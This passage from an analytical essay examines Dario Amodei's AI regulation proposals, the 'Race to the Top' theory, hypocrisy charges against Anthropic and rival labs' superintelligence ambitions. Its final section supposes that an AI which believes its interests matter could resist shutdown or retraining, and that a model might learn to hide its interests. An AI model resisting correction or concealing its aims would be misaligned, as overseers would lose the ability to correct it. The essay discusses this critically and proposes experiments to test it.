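The second part of his answer, coordination with China, depends on what each country expects to gain. The score of 4 for racing alone holds only if the winner can control what it builds. If racing alone also carried a chance of a disaster, scored at −10 for the winner, it would be worth less than the 3 points from pacing together once that chance exceeded about 7%, because 4 × 0.93 − 10 × 0.07 is roughly 3. Each country would then prefer to pace if it could be sure the other was pacing too. But it might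 still race if it expected the other to, since a disaster abroad could reach it anyway.

In that situation an agreement could work if both sides could verify it, but Douglas doubts that they could. He argues that, unlike a nuclear warhead, which has only one purpose, the same AI system can serve a business or an army, so inspectors could not easily tell permitted work from forbidden work. Douglas reports that Amodei concedes an agreement would have to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, because a country that cheated in secret could tilt the balance of power. A narrow agreement, such as the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has set up with China, meets this condition but does not slow either country down.

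## Calling for moderation while building superintelligence

Amodei is asking companies and governments to slow down while his company builds some of the world's most capable AI. Gryzinski (2026) draws this contrast in the headline of a column for the Brazilian magazine Veja, *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer “dominar o mundo”* ("Dario Amodei advocates moderating AI, but his crowd wants to 'dominate the world'"). The summary beneath it adds that humans now talk of creating a god and gaining unprecedented power.

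### What the Veja column was answering

The column went online at 6:09 a.m. in Brasília on 30 November, which was 1:09 a.m. in San Francisco. Amodei published the November essay the same day, so Gryzinski had almost certainly finished writing before it appeared. The column is therefore not a response to the five principles.

Gryzinski may be responding to a dispute from the week before the column. Reports of that dispute include both themes of the column's headline and summary, world domination and the creation of a god. On 24 November, Novara Media's *Anthropic Staff Openly Talk About 'Taking Over the World'* (2026) relayed a claim by the physicist Max Tegmark. The next day, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described an old Anthropic slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied within hours, and Brazilian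 media had reported his reply by 26 November. The September essay is another possibility, but it fits less well. Veja had covered it in Ferraz (2026), *CEO da Anthropic pede que empresas desacelerem avanço da inteligência artificial*, which reported Amodei's warning that safety mechanisms might not keep up with new capabilities.

"Sua turma" ("his crowd") could mean Anthropic's staff or the leaders of the AI industry in general. How well the contrast holds up depends on which group is meant.

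### Talk of power inside Anthropic

Tegmark, a professor at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He told Novara Media that Anthropic employees who have been drinking often start discussing "overthrowing the US government and taking over the world". He added that they tend not to use those words and instead speak of "alignment without control", which he considers a code phrase.

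The phrase refers to keeping AI in check by giving it good values rather than through direct human control. Someone could think this method safer without wanting to overthrow anybody, so the talk of world domination is Tegmark's interpretation of private remarks by people he does not name. Landymore (2026), in *MIT Professor Says After a Few Drinks, Anthropic Employees Start Talking*, calls his claims "extraordinary" but finds them plausible for an industry in which many leaders believe they are creating a machine god. Tegmark's underlying concern doesn't depend on the anecdote. If no government could control a very powerful AI, whoever chose its values would have enormous influence.

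Other evidence shows that some people at Anthropic do expect the company to become very powerful. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) excerpts a Washington Post profile based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos. According to the profile, staff treat it as obvious that AI will inevitably supersede humans. A former employee described the prevailing attitude as "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power".

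Mills reports that some employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and cites similar remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei argued that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024, he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, possibly using principles derived from human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

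Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) explains that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it perform tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Estadão's *'Absurdo', diz CEO da Anthropic sobre entregar livre arbítrio para IA* adds that he would accept limits even on some tasks, because of job losses or because people would rather do the work themselves. One of his examples was Claude building frontier models.

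This distinction explains the remark about life-critical cases. It is a weaker explanation for the remark about distributing resources, because who gets what is a political question. However, Amodei offered that idea only as one possible future.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing a book about the race to build AI, thinks the reply misses the main issue. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such a technology at all. Lovely doubts any public would vote for a machine designed to replace its labour, and says Amodei has made the decision for everyone else. In September, when a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he feared a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight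 by several democracies, which he thought would take years to arrange. Yet he has written that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027.

Four days after Lovely's article, Amodei proposed letting the government block the training of a model. An elected government could use that power to refuse to allow the most advanced systems. But Lovely wants the public to decide before companies build, and under the outline companies may build unless officials find a reason to stop them.

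### What rival leaders say they are building

If "his crowd" means the industry's leaders, they have stated their ambitions publicly. In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was "before anything else" a "superintelligence research company". The following month, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring it to everyone. When SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, Musk described the combined mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun".

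Amodei shares the aim of building AI that surpasses people, though he prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work by itself for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. That is close to what the others call superintelligence. Anthropic is also trying to automate more of its own research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and speeds up the development of the next model.

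Other leaders of AI companies have also warned about superintelligence. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and helped found OpenAI ten months later. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and incorporated xAI the same month. By November 2026 leaders at OpenAI and Meta were presenting themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Mills, Musk has long expected superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", though he has backed technology to link brains with computers so that people can keep up.

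Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He offers no product comparison in the passages Mills quotes, and OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence five days later. His goal is much the same as his rivals', but he differs most clearly in asking for specific legal duties, including a compulsory wait and a government power to stop training.

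### The Race to the Top

Amodei defends building what he warns about with his "Race to the Top" theory, that a careful company at the front can get the others to adopt safer practices. In the November essay, he writes that he hesitated over whether to work on AI at all. He founded Anthropic on the idea that such a company could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without it.

He describes three ways this could happen. Anthropic can publish safety techniques that other companies adopt. Its practices can attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match them. It can also help the public oversee the industry better by publishing detailed analyses of risk. He compares the second effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because rivals respond to the competition for staff and customers without anyone coordinating them. He denies that the theory means building safe AI faster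 than others can build unsafe AI.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's example influenced other companies' safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Governments were also pressing companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example may have been only part of the reason.

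Amodei admits there is a tension, because a leading company also speeds up the field. Competitors work faster to catch up, and investors put more money into the race. Anthropic was once more cautious about this. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023 that it had held back the first version of Claude the year before, and that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. Mills writes that by November 2026 many people saw Anthropic as the company in the lead.

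Whether the theory works depends on the size of the two effects. In a 2022 memo quoted by Slashdot, Amodei put the chance that AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30% on the trajectory at that time. If the risk without Anthropic were 25%, and the company's presence sped up the race enough to raise it to 30%, its good influence would have to cut that risk by more than a sixth to leave the world better off than if Anthropic had never existed. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei is making a judgement when he says the record "validates the overall strategy."

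The industry's history is a serious objection to the argument that a more trustworthy company should be at the front. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company more focused on safety. Musk, who had come to distrust OpenAI, then started xAI. Each founder had a reason to believe the argument, and each added another competitor to the race. Because the argument has led several rivals to build the same dangerous technology, it is a poor guide to whether any one of them should build it.

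Amodei could answer that the race would continue without him. The leading developers are so close that if Anthropic closed tomorrow, it would probably delay frontier progress by only a few months, and the field would lose one of its more careful developers. This is a better reason for staying in the race now than for having joined it, since six years of competition from Anthropic may have sped up the other developers by much more than a few months.

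Competition can also change a careful company. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment from its 2023 policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, partly because its competitors had made no such commitment. The change weakened Anthropic's safety policy, but it also supports Amodei's case for a law that binds everyone. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a company can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic could manage the problem if it mainly requires competence and concern for safety, but he considers the outlook grim for everyone if it is much harder than that.

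### Hypocrisy and error

Some critics directly accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. *Anthropic IPO Clouds AI Earth Control Debate* (Blake, 2026) reports that on 18 November, Tegmark and more than 80 other people signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" accusing the company of pursuing recursive self-improvement while warning of its risks. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) contrasts the company's "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse with its share offering and the breakneck pace of the technology.

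A hypocrite does not live by the standard he professes. Amodei's main standard is that the law should make every frontier company slow down, including his own, and continuing to build before such a law exists does not violate it. Similarly, a factory owner can sincerely support a higher minimum wage without being the only one to raise wages, which would lose him customers to cheaper competitors.

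The charge is stronger where Amodei makes promises about Anthropic itself. On the day its shares began trading, he said that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they are safe and will remain under human control. He did not make this conditional on what rivals do. But in its filing to investors, Anthropic treats most of pacing as workable only if the whole industry does it, and the voluntary delays it has announced are short. Amodei has also promised to stop if nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say in the November essay what evidence would make him stop, so outsiders cannot tell whether he is keeping that promise.

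Amodei's proposal could be right even if he is a hypocrite, just as a heavy smoker can be right to warn against smoking. Rejecting a claim because the speaker does not act on it is a fallacy, which philosophers call *tu quoque*. Amodei could also be sincere and still propose a law that does more harm than good. To show that he is wrong, a critic has to argue about the risks, how the rules would affect them, and the rules' downsides.

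Inconsistency also doesn't show which half of a person's position is wrong. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can conclude that Amodei should stop warning about it and drop the proposed law, while someone who thinks it is real can conclude that he should stop building. Jacob Coxon, who is in the second group, left Anthropic in September after three years as a researcher because he was alarmed by what he had seen there, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. If Coxon is right, Amodei's outline is too weak, and conservatives who cite the same inconsistency as a reason not to regulate are drawing the wrong conclusion.

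Hypocrisy matters when other people have to rely on someone's word. A reader who doubts that Anthropic will keep its promises has less reason to accept voluntary pacing and more reason to want rules that officials can enforce.

### Sacks and Frankenstein

David Sacks, invoking Frankenstein, also objects to training an AI to see itself as a being with moral status, meaning one whose interests matter for their own sake. His objection doesn't depend on whether a company is consistent, because a company could follow all its own principles and still create a dangerous machine this way.

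An AI that believed its interests mattered might see shutdown or retraining as a wrong and resist it. If the AI were also very capable, its resistance could be hard to overcome. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain, and asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight whether or not it has moral status. Sacks could reply that these two lessons might conflict, and that nobody knows which would prevail in a more powerful model.

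The comparison with Frankenstein partly weakens his argument, because in Mary Shelley's novel the creature turns violent after its maker abandons it and other people reject it. A reader could as easily conclude that makers should take their creations' interests seriously. Training a model to deny that it has interests might also teach it to hide any it might have.

Researchers could settle part of this dispute by training otherwise similar models to hold different views of their own moral status and comparing how often each resists shutdown. The risk assessments in Amodei's first principle would cover alignment, and embedded evaluators could check how a company trains its models to think about themselves. Sacks has said he would accept independent auditors, who could investigate his worry without first deciding whether an AI can have moral status.
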